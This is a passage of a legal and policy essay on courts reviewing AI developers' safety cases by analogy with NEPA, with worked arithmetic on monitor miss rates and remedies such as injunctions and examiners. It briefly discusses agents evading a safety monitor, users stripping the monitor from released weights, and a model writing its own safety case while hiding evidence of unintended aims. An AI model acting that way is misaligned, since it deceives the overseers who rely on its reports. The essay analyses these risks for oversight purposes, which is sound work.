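| Options considered | Launch, or launch with an on-screen warning | Launch, wait six weeks, launch to fewer customers, or have people approve payments |
| Reply to an outside critic | "Our methods meet industry standards" | A calculation and a plan for more tests |

The critic, an outside tester, warned that agents left to work for hours might do harm up to five times as often as in the company's short tests. The reply in the long version did not mention how long the agents worked.

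### Going through the checks

The long version's first draft already contained the final conclusion, and the company had signed launch contracts that made no exception for a failed test. This timing is a warning sign, though not proof. The analysis in the short version at least affected the timetable. According to the minutes, executives postponed their decision by ten days so that staff could finish testing teams of agents.

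The long version is also too narrow. Customers run agents in teams from the day they sign up, so a test of one agent leaves out part of what the company is selling. Both of its options are the same launch, and nobody considered a smaller one. The state could not win on that point alone, but the smaller launch becomes relevant again when the judge chooses an order.

Both versions rely on the same test of the monitor, which caught 297 of 300 staged harmful actions. It missed 1%, but the rate might be higher or lower in another 300 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The judge should use the upper figure because the company claims that the danger stays below a limit.

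For the agent itself, the highest failure rate still consistent with n clean tests is about 3/n. The judge can then multiply:

unstopped harmful actions a day = tasks a day × rate of harmful actions × share the monitor misses

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible rate of harmful actions | 3/3,000 = 0.1% | 3/300,000 = 0.001% |
| Harmful actions a day in 2 million tasks | Up to 2,000 | Up to 20 |
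| Missed by the monitor, at 2.9% | Up to about 58 | Up to about 0.6 |
| The same, if the critic's factor of five is right | Up to about 290 | Up to about 2.9 |
| The company's limit | 10 | 10 |

The company told customers that its tests showed the agent was within the limit, but 3,000 tests could not show that. With this monitor, the company would have needed about 17,400 clean tests just to bring the long version's figure down from 58 unstopped harmful actions a day to ten. The long version doesn't show that the agent actually takes 58 such actions a day, and the true number could be zero. A judge can find that the tests didn't support the company's claim and still defer to the engineers' choice of tests.

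The calculation assumes that the tests were independent of one another and resembled real work, that the same was true of the staged attempts, and that the monitor misses real harmful actions no more often than staged ones. If these assumptions hold, multiplying the two upper limits is cautious, because the combined rate would be that high only if both rates were close to their limits.

The company's expert could object that an upper limit is not a best guess. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of a first failure after n successes is 1/(n + 2). After 3,000 clean tests, that gives about 670 harmful actions a day. If the monitor misses 1% of them, about seven get through, which is within the limit. The expert would have a point, and the company would have a good defence if it had written "our best estimate is seven, but it could be above fifty"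 instead of giving a flat assurance.

The short version has its own weaknesses. The agent might rarely do harm, but do it mostly in ways the monitor can't see. If the monitor missed more than half of 20 real harmful actions, the total missed would exceed ten. The state's expert should therefore ask who staged the 300 attempts and whether they tried to evade the monitor. Harm could also come in bursts, if one faulty update made thousands of agents repeat the same mistake in one afternoon. An average of 0.6 a day does little to rule that out. These are real gaps, but the state would need some evidence that they were large enough to use up a seventeenfold margin.

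### Which defects matter

The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges reviewing an agency to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", meaning they should overlook mistakes that did no harm. In environmental cases, the Ninth Circuit makes "a pragmatic judgment" about whether a study's form, content and preparation encourage informed decisions and informed public participation, according to an opinion on Justia. Under the same opinion, a combination of deficiencies can make a study inadequate.

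Courts can forgive some errors. Environmental Law Reporter's *Del Norte, County of v. United States* describes a case in which the Interior Department filed its final study with the Environmental Protection Agency before sending it to the agencies that had commented. That broke the rules, but the court called the violation trivial and refused to overturn the decision. Perkins Coie reports that in a case under California's environmental review law, the court could not see how a seven percent error in a county's emissions figures would have prevented an informed decision.

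The Ninth Circuit went further in a 2017 case about a Navy wharf for handling explosives. The Navy had disclosed too little in the appendices to its study and had not revealed the results of its consultation with a safety board. According to Perkins Coie, the court held both violations harmless because disclosure would not have improved public participation or changed the Navy's decision. A judge should hesitate before extending that ruling to a developer that conceals an outside tester's doubts about its main safeguard. Customers relying on an assurance would want to know about those doubts, whether or not disclosure would have changed the developer's decision.

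Suppose the short version counts 300,000 tests, but 1,400 of them crashed before they finished. Correcting the total to 298,600 raises the limit on harmful actions from 20 a day to 20.1. The error is harmless if the crashes had nothing to do with harmful actions, which the company should have checked. Even if it didn't, the final figure would reach ten only if about 40 of the crashed tests involved a harmful action.

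The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it matters. A seven percent error would move the short version's estimate from 0.58 to 0.62, but the same error in a safety case that had estimated 9.5 would push the figure past ten. The critic's warning also matters more in the long version. The short version's conclusion would have survived even if the warning had been ignored, whereas taking it into account in the long version makes a bad result five times worse.

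The late date does not change the arithmetic. If the company had finished the short version three days before launch, the judge would have a reason to look closely at the evidence, but the evidence would be just as strong. The spelling mistakes and missing diagrams don't matter either. The long version's 412 pages and careful layout don't make up for the missing tests, though good diagrams may help a reader find the gap.

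Courts often call an error harmless when the decision would have been the same without it. Under that test, a company that was always going to launch could call every omission from a performative safety case harmless, because the case never affected the decision. The judge should instead ask what a company that took the evidence seriously, and meant to keep to its own limit, might have decided. Such a company might well have waited to launch when faced with a possible 58 unstopped actions a day.

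The Supreme Court has given little guidance on how sure a judge must be that an agency's error was harmless. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had told e-cigarette makers that it would consider their plans for keeping products away from minors, but then did not review the plans individually. It argued that this was harmless because it had found every plan it did review inadequate. In *A Small Step to a Better APA*, published in Notice & Comment, the law professor Nicholas Bagley explains that the Court said the Fifth Circuit had been too quick to require a new decision, but mostly left open what counts as harmless. Bagley found the agency's argument reasonable.

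A developer that skipped a test promised in its framework might likewise argue that its earlier models had all passed. That argument would be weaker than the FDA's, because a new model may have abilities the earlier ones lacked. Under SB 53, breaking the framework is a violation even if it did no harm, though the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

### Cancelling a decision or sending it back

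If a federal agency had approved the agent based on the long version, a court that found the approval unlawful would have two main choices: cancel it (vacatur), or send it back to the agency for more work and leave it in force meanwhile (remand without vacatur). The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1993), in which the Commission had charged licensees for certain waste-disposal costs by class instead of individually. The court weighed how serious the defects were, and so how much doubt they cast on the decision, against the disruption that cancelling it would cause.

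*Standing Rock* shows how the balance can shift in environmental cases. The Army Corps had not written an environmental impact statement at all, so the D.C. Circuit asked whether the Corps could justify skipping that step, not whether it would eventually approve the pipeline again. Otherwise, the court reasoned, agencies confident of eventual approval could "build first and conduct comprehensive reviews later". Cancelling the approval still did not shut down the pipeline.

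Four years later, the same court drew a finer distinction in a case about two gas export terminals and a pipeline in Texas. In August 2024, it had cancelled the approvals because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had skipped several required steps, including a supplementary study. On rehearing, the court left the approvals in force (Garcia, 2025, *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*). The skipped steps were important but limited to particular subjects, and the Commission had already written long impact statements after more than three years of review. The projects had been in development for over eight years, and one terminal alone was expected to supply about 6% of current world demand for liquefied natural gas.

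*Seven County* made courts less likely to cancel an approval. The Supreme Court remarked that a flawed study may not require cancellation "absent reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project". A commentary from the American College of Environmental Lawyers calls this a "no harm-no foul" rule. When the Utah railway case returned to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the court sent it back to the Surface Transportation Board and refused the challengers' request to cancel the approval again.

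In *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied both tests to a sale of offshore oil and gas leases. The government had offered leases on about 73 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico after relying on outdated emissions data and ignoring a report that an endangered whale ranged more widely than experts had thought. While the parties argued about the remedy, the government wrote another study and reaffirmed the sale. The judge treated this as a sign that the government could justify the same decision, without ruling on whether the new study was adequate. Companies had paid almost $250 million for the leases, and the judge counted that against cancellation even though they had bid knowing about the lawsuit.

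A developer could copy the government's tactic and run 300,000 tests after the state sues. The results would come too late to justify its earlier assurance, but they would be a good reason not to restrict the agent now. That seems fair, provided the judge checks the new tests more closely than the judge in *Healthy Gulf* did. WilmerHale advises project sponsors that reaching milestones such as the start of construction can strengthen their arguments against vacatur. An AI company might respond by signing up as many customers as it could before trial, which would be more troubling than late testing.

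Courts still cancel some decisions. The National Law Review describes a case after *Seven County* in which a court did so even though the agencies might have given better reasons on remand. Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* discusses a proposal to end such cancellations in NEPA cases. Under the proposal, a court could only send the study back to be corrected within 180 days, and the project would continue in the meantime. At a round table on the subject, critics objected that courts would then be unable to hold agencies to account even in extreme cases. The objection seems especially strong for an AI agent, because at 58 harmful actions a day, more than 10,000 could go unstopped in 180 days, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

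On these tests, a court would have good grounds to cancel an approval based on the long version. The company's own framework rules out a launch above the limit, which supplies the "reason to believe" that *Seven County* requires. Disruption should also count for less than it did with the terminals, because many customers could go back to an older version of the agent within days. It would count for more if hospitals or banks had reorganised their work around the new version.

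### What a court could order the company to do

No agency approved the agent, so the judge has no approval to cancel. To stop or limit its use, the judge would have to issue an injunction, an order requiring the company to do something or not to do it. In federal court, proof of a violation is not enough to get an injunction.

The leading environmental case is *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had genetically engineered to survive weedkiller. The Agriculture Department had lifted its restrictions on the crop without writing an impact statement. The trial judge cancelled that decision, barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it had finished the statement, and banned almost all planting nationwide. The Supreme Court reversed the last two orders by 7 to 1. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a plaintiff seeking an injunction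 must show that the injury is irreparable, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Judges may not put a "thumb on the scales" in favour of an injunction just because the violation was environmental.

Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that limited planting, far from other alfalfa, might pose almost no risk, so a total ban went too far. In the AI example, that reasoning favours limiting the agent's use over shutting it down. Alito also noted that the ban added nothing, because cancelling the department's decision had already made almost all planting unlawful. That argument doesn't apply against a private company, because no cancelled approval has already made the agent's use unlawful.

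The state would sue in a California court, where the Attorney General may have an easier task. The California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corporation v. County of Imperial* (1983) applies when a public body asks a court to stop a violation of a law that specifically provides for injunctions. If the public body will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this.

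A judge who found against the long version might order the following:

1. Within a week, the company tells every customer that its tests did not show the agent was within the limit.
2. Within 60 days, it files a new assessment that covers teams of agents and long tasks and answers the outside tester.
3. Until the judge accepts that assessment, the agent performs no more than 60,000 tasks a day, and agents do not work in teams.
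4. An outside examiner, whom the judge selects and the company pays, inspects the logs and reports to the court every month.

The cap of 60,000 tasks a day is based on the company's own evidence. At 340,000 tasks a day, the long version's results would put the upper figure at about ten. Dividing 340,000 by five, to allow for the outside tester's warning, gives roughly 69,000, and the cap is slightly lower to leave some margin. For an agent that does 2 million tasks a day, this is close to a shutdown, but the company could end it quickly. About 87,000 clean tests under the right conditions would support full use, even with the factor of five.

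Corrected statements are the easiest of these orders to justify because they fit the state's claim best. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that required the maker of Listerine to state in its next $10 million of advertising that the mouthwash did not prevent colds.

A cap on use is harder to get, because the company could withdraw its assurance and argue that it was no longer deceiving anyone. The state would then have to show that running the agent was itself unlawful, unfair or a public nuisance. Settlements offer some precedent for such limits. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had used the technology without reasonable safeguards and had not tested its accuracy. Because Rite Aid settled, the case doesn't show what a judge would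 have imposed on a company that contested the allegations.

The company could also argue that judges should not run an AI business. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to enforce nursing-home staffing rules because enforcement would have required complex calculations and continuing supervision. An order based on the company's own limit, with clear conditions for ending the order, would be less open to that objection than an order to make the agent "safe".

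The outside examiner would reduce the burden on the judge. Volkswagen accepted an independent monitor for three years as part of its 2017 guilty plea over diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. In the alfalfa case, Justice John Paul Stevens noted in dissent that the Agriculture Department had admitted it could not inspect the crops already planted, which was a good reason to doubt that anyone would enforce its proposed conditions. The examiner likewise needs direct access to the logs, because conditions are hard to enforce if no one can check compliance.

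Penalties would punish the company for what it had already said, but they wouldn't make the agent safer. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the company sent its assurance to 40,000 customers and each message counted as one, the maximum would be $100 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

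If the company had written the short version, the judge would probably order none of this. The state might still persuade the company to correct the test count and repeat the monitor trial with people trying to evade the monitor.

### When the model can't be recalled

The company in the example can obey a cap because it runs the agent on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. An order to stop distributing the weights would bind the developer, but thousands of other people might already have copies.

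The short version would not support publishing the weights. Users could remove the monitor, and then up to 20 harmful actions in every 2 million tasks would go unstopped, twice the company's limit. Nobody would control the number of tasks either. To publish the weights, a developer would need a new safety case that did not rely on the monitor.

The alfalfa case shows how much can happen before a court acts. The farmers and environmental groups who sued had not asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case is pending. For about two years, anyone could plant the crop, and more than 3,000 farmers in 48 states planted an estimated 220,000 acres. The trial judge let these growers harvest and sell what they had already planted. Pollen can carry an engineered gene to a neighbour's field, but officials could find the fields. Copies of an AI model can be harder to find because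 they can sit unnoticed on private computers anywhere in the world.

A plaintiff worried about the release of a model's weights therefore has to go to court before it happens. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff seeking a federal preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit sometimes accepts "serious questions" about the merits in place of likely success if the hardships tilt sharply towards the plaintiff. The hardships might tilt that way here, because no later order could fully correct the release of a dangerous model, while wrongly delaying a safe one for two months would set the developer and its users back two months.

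That argument could justify delaying almost any release, so the plaintiff should have to identify a specific gap in the evidence, such as the safety case's reliance on a removable monitor. The developer would also argue that stopping it from publishing weights violates the First Amendment. Outsiders may not learn about the gap until the developer publishes its risk summaries on the day of release, but employees and the Attorney General are more likely to find out earlier.

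After release, a court can still order the developer to remove its own copies from public sites, warn the people most at risk, and give defenders the details of any weakness it knows about. It might also make the developer pay for protection. In the *ConAgra* litigation, nobody could recall lead paint from the walls of old houses, but the California courts ordered the companies to pay into a fund to find and deal with the lead.

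## Whether hard-look review improves decisions or only documents

Borrowing tests from environmental law makes sense only if hard-look review improves decisions. If fifty years of lawsuits have only taught agencies to write longer studies, reviewing AI developers the same way would lengthen safety cases without making models safer. The evidence is thinner than either side usually admits, because researchers can't observe what agencies would have decided without NEPA. They have mostly measured the number of lawsuits, the length of the studies and the time they took, though one team checked whether the studies' forecasts came true.

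### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

The Congressional Research Service reports that fewer than 1% of the federal actions subject to NEPA have led to litigation. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) puts the figure at about one decision in 450. It compares the 1,499 suits that the White House council recorded from 2001 to 2013, about 115 a year, with roughly 51,000 decisions a year. The number of decisions is an estimate because no agency keeps a central count of the smaller reviews.

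Most of those 51,000 decisions are categorical exclusions, which few people would bother to challenge. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 major projects with an environmental impact statement (EIS) completed between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of them, including half the pipelines, 38% of the wind projects and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a paper from the research group Resources for the Future, gives nearly a third for solar and half for wind. The two studies rank solar and wind in opposite orders, so neither set of figures is precise, but both are far above one in 450. The release of a frontier model has more in common with a pipeline than with a routine permit, so developers should expect the higher rate of lawsuits if courts ever review safety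 cases this way.

How often agencies win depends on which cases a researcher counts. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, found that agencies won about 80% of 387 NEPA appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* objected that most suits start in trial courts and that a study of appeals misses those that end there. The institute's second study, *The Procedural Hangover*, added trial courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. It found that 26% of rulings identified a legal flaw and required the agency to revise or redo its work. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) calls the second study better but complains that its sweeping conclusions ignore the limitations it admits.

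According to the tables in Ruple and Race, courts ruled 312 times between 2005 and 2013 on whether a final EIS was adequate, and held that it was inadequate 130 times (42%). The figure is rough because Ruple and Race had to accept the government's own coding of the cases, but it suggests that agencies were less successful in defending their most elaborate documents than the 80% figure implies.

Agencies would win most of these lawsuits if judicial review were pointless, but also if the threat of it worked very well, because an agency that expects a lawsuit can repair its study before publishing it and will then probably win. The agencies' high win rate is therefore not enough to support the Breakthrough Institute's inference that litigation seldom changes an agency's study.

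### Pages and years

State highway departments drafted 423 impact statements in the summer of 1971, and Bennon and Wilson report that most had fewer than 15 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) gives a median of 445 pages for 568 final statements, and a median of another 432 for their appendices. Regulations at the time set a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, but only a quarter of the statements had 300 pages or fewer. The council's count includes some material that the limit excluded, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the overrun. The council named fear of lawsuits as one possible cause but did not measure its effect.

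The median time to complete an environmental impact statement, from the first public notice to the final document, fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council did not try to identify what causes delay, and an applicant or Congress can delay a study just as an agency can.

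A lawsuit then adds a median of one year and seven months, according to the Breakthrough Institute, and 7% of projects spend more than six years in court. The institute's main example is a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California to reduce wildfire risk. The Forest Service finished its review in 2012. An environmental group sued in 2013 over the northern spotted owl, and in February 2017 a judge halted the project, ruling that the agency had not taken a hard look. The judge lifted the order in March 2018 after the agency supplied more information, and the Ninth Circuit sided with the agency in 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in the state's history burned all of the project's land.

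The institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. It is also unclear how much of the delay the court caused, because more than two years passed between the end of the injunction and the fire. But an agency with an appeal pending may reasonably hesitate to start work, so a lawsuit can hold up a project even when no court order forbids the work.

Ruple and Race warn that rushing an environmental impact statement (EIS) may invite a lawsuit. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years over an EIS and attracted 1.4 times its proportionate share of EIS litigation, while the Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and attracted 0.3 times its share. But they compared only eight agencies, and the pattern was not statistically significant. The difference between these two agencies may instead reflect stronger opposition to logging than to roads.

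### Whether the forecasts came true

*Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (Culhane, 1987) reports an audit of whether EISs were right, which lawsuits and page counts cannot show. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher chose 29 statements, mostly from the mid-1970s, on projects such as dams, highways, power plants and housing, and found 1,105 forecasts in them. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team then visited the sites, collected records, interviewed people who knew the projects, and compared 239 of the forecasts with what had happened.

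Only 15 of the 239 forecasts were plainly inconsistent with the outcome, and the interviews turned up just three effects that nobody had predicted. But only about 30% of the forecasts were close without qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. In St. Paul, Minnesota, for example, the government predicted that local schools had room for the children from a new housing development. Enrolment could have fallen or nearly doubled without proving the forecast wrong.

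In one of the failures, the study for a housing estate in Virginia ruled out any possibility that bullets would overshoot a nearby police firing range. In April 1983, a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens on the estate.

The audit supports a modest view of NEPA. The forecasts were not systematically wrong, so the studies had some value, but the forecasts were often too vague to check. A developer that describes its model's risk as "low" has made a vague forecast like the one in St. Paul. A court could reasonably give more credit to a developer that predicts, say, no more than two containment failures in the next six months, because the developer will have to explain the result in its next safety case. But Culhane and colleagues measured accuracy, and even a perfect forecast may have had no influence on the decision.

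### Defensive drafting

Joseph Sax, a law professor who had campaigned for citizens' right to sue over the environment, wrote in *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA* (1973) that he knew of no solid evidence that requiring detailed findings improves official decisions. He called faith in procedural reform "about nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". On this view, an agency that wants to build a dam will still build it after learning to write whatever a court requires.

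Court review can lengthen the documents, according to a passage by Bennon and Wilson quoted in the forestry blog post *High litigation rates for energy projects* (2023). Judges defer to an agency on subjects it has studied but are much less forgiving about subjects it left out, so opponents search for omissions and agencies study everything to protect themselves. *Seven County* should weaken this incentive, since judges now defer more on scope as well.

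Bradley Karkkainen developed the criticism in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren 2025) cites that article to support the claim that agencies trying to avoid litigation produce excessively long and legally dense statements. Karkkainen also objected that NEPA puts almost all the effort into predicting effects before a project starts rather than checking them afterwards. He proposed making agencies monitor the results and adjust their safeguards when a prediction failed. This would suit AI better than dams, because a developer can monitor its model every day and change it within hours.

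In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley argued that lawyers call for new procedures whenever they distrust government, and that the procedures mostly help people who want nothing to happen and can afford to sue. Some of the Breakthrough Institute's figures fit that account. Ten groups filed 67% of the appeals over forest management and won only 23% of the appeals they filed, and their suits delayed even the projects that survived by an average of 3.7 years.

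Bagley's objection has less force against a review of AI companies. He worried about a government too burdened by procedure to protect the public, whereas a slow safety review would hold back a private company. But a company can also use procedure against a regulator, by demanding a hard look at every restriction the regulator imposes. Advocates of strong AI regulation should therefore be careful about how many of NEPA's procedural requirements they recommend for the regulator itself.

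### What the duty changed inside agencies

The best defence of NEPA is its effect on planning inside agencies, which court records don't capture. Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service for *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). To write impact statements, agencies full of engineers and foresters had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists. The specialists then took part in planning, where they could get a bad project changed or dropped before anyone published a study of it. Taylor found that their influence depended on outsiders. A biologist with no authority could get a hearing by pointing out that opponents would sue and a judge would read the file.

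Senior officials have sometimes given NEPA credit too. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a congressional committee "thank God for NEPA", because the review had helped him resist pressure to choose the wrong technology for a reactor to make nuclear weapons material. One official's recollection is weak evidence, but Watkins described a study influencing a decision, which is the effect Sax doubted.

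Taylor's account also offers the most promising reason for courts to review safety cases. Frontier developers already employ people who worry about catastrophic risk, but those people may lose arguments to colleagues trying to meet a launch date. If executives expect a judge to ask how they answered an internal objection, the person who raised it has more bargaining power. This effect depends on executives thinking that review is likely, and at present they have little reason to think so.

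### When companies assess themselves

Taylor studied public agencies with a legal duty to consider the environment. In the 2021 article *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst asks what happens when a law gives technology companies a similar duty. Selbst's examples are systems that screen job applicants, refuse loans or help doctors. Selbst thinks an assessment is most useful where the harms are poorly understood and only the builder has the knowledge to study them. But an assessment can also easily fail in those cases, because the law has to rely on the company's cooperation, and the company will fit the duty into existing routines that it designed to make money and avoid liability.

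Selbst says an assessment has two purposes. The first is to make builders think about harm while they can still change the design, though Selbst expects little progress on this in the short term. The second is to leave records that regulators can later use to learn what companies tested and why. Even patchy compliance would serve the second purpose, and over the years the habit of keeping records might help make the industry more accountable. Learning from past records suits loan decisions better than catastrophes, because regulators can learn from thousands of unfair refusals but would not want to wait for several models to escape before learning from them.

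Experience in New York City supports the pessimistic half of the argument. A city law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Vague safety frameworks create the same difficulty under SB 53.

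Courts can make the problem worse. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied about a thousand federal job discrimination decisions. They found that, over time, judges increasingly treated the existence of a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as a sign that the employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked. If judges treated safety cases the same way, court review would reward performative ones.

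An assessment also needs a reader with the power to act on it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor has to explain its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. On that definition, a company that publishes a report and waits for comments has been open but is not yet accountable. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk but cannot stop a release. A court can demand answers and order changes, so it is a forum in this sense, but it usually sees the safety case only after the company has acted on it.

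### When a model drafts the safety case

Length and detail were never good evidence of thought, and language models have made them weaker evidence. A company that wanted 400 pages of plausible engineering used to have to pay people who understood the subject, and some of them might have noticed a problem. A language model can now produce those pages in an afternoon.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all developers are careful. Careful developers produce a detailed safety case 90% of the time, and careless ones, put off by the work, only 30% of the time. The chance that a detailed safety case came from a careful developer is

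0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

If cheap drafting raises the careless developers' figure to 85%, the chance falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The judge started with a chance of 50%, so the detail now says almost nothing about who wrote the document.

Saren reports that federal agencies have begun to try out AI for impact statements, and argues that tight deadlines and page limits encourage this. Saren expects a legal challenge to succeed most easily when nobody can trace how the software reached a conclusion, or when the software has replaced public comment and consultation between agencies. The article proposes that judges decide legal questions themselves and test the technical output for reliability, as *Daubert* requires for expert witnesses. It also calls for systems that auditors can inspect and for human checks at critical stages.

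Judges reviewing an agency's record do not normally apply *Daubert*, so the proposal to apply it to drafting software would be a considerable change in NEPA cases. It would fit better in a suit against a developer that offers its safety case as proof. Even then, inspecting the software would miss the main danger, a fluent account of a test that was poor or never took place. A court should examine evidence that a model cannot supply by writing well, such as the original logs, the stored copy of the tested system, and proof that the company delayed or changed something because of a result.

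Machine drafting also gives courts new evidence. If staff told the drafting model to "write a safety case showing that this system is below the threshold", the prompt is a dated record that they chose the conclusion before the case was written. An expert could also give the same model much worse test results. If the new draft had the same conclusion, the original would fit the definition of performative almost exactly, because its conclusion did not depend on the results. The experiment is limited because output varies between runs and because it tests only the drafting. Executives might still have cancelled the release after reading a draft with the worse results.

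The same tools also make reading less work. An opponent with few staff could use a model to compare thousands of pages with the test logs and list every contradiction, if a court had made the company hand over the logs. The worst arrangement would be for a developer to let the model under assessment write its own safety case. If the model had aims its developer did not intend, it could leave out the evidence of them, and readers of a polished document would have no reason to look for what was missing.

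### Models that change faster than courts rule

The median NEPA lawsuit lasts one year and seven months. A company that replaces its main model every four months would release four more in that time, so the judge would be ruling on a model no longer in use. In federal court, the company might ask the judge to dismiss a request for an injunction as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. An exception covers disputes that end too quickly to be litigated, but the plaintiff has to show a reasonable prospect of facing the same conduct again.

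Delay matters less in claims for money, because a company still owes penalties or compensation for a model it has retired. A ruling about reasoning can also apply to later models. If a court holds that tests of single agents cannot support a promise about teams of agents, the company has to take account of that in its next safety case.

A court-appointed examiner, like the one in the office agent example, could save the judge time. The 2002 settlement of the federal government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts, who had access to the company's source code, to check that Microsoft kept its promises. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee stayed in place until 2011, through several generations of software.

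However, a judge cannot delegate the whole case to someone else. Earlier in the Microsoft litigation, the trial judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to propose findings of fact and law. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the appointment in 1998 because deciding the merits was the judge's job. Companies may also resist a monitor they did not choose. In 2013, a judge appointed one for Apple in a case about e-book prices. Apple objected to the monitor's rate of $1,100 an hour and took the dispute to an appeals court.

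Auditors paid by the industry have a different weakness. Selbst warns that they depend on a reputation for friendliness to the companies they assess, and the independent adviser on the Nimrod shows how little such a check can add. Paying auditors through the court would help, but a court can appoint one only after somebody has sued. Regular audits like those Illinois will require from 2028 can start before a lawsuit, but the auditor then has no judge to turn to if the company refuses access.

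An auditor's terms of appointment matter as much as the auditor's skill. Under the Microsoft settlement, nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence, and its members could not testify. An AI auditor working under the same terms could find that a safety case was false and be unable to tell the judge.
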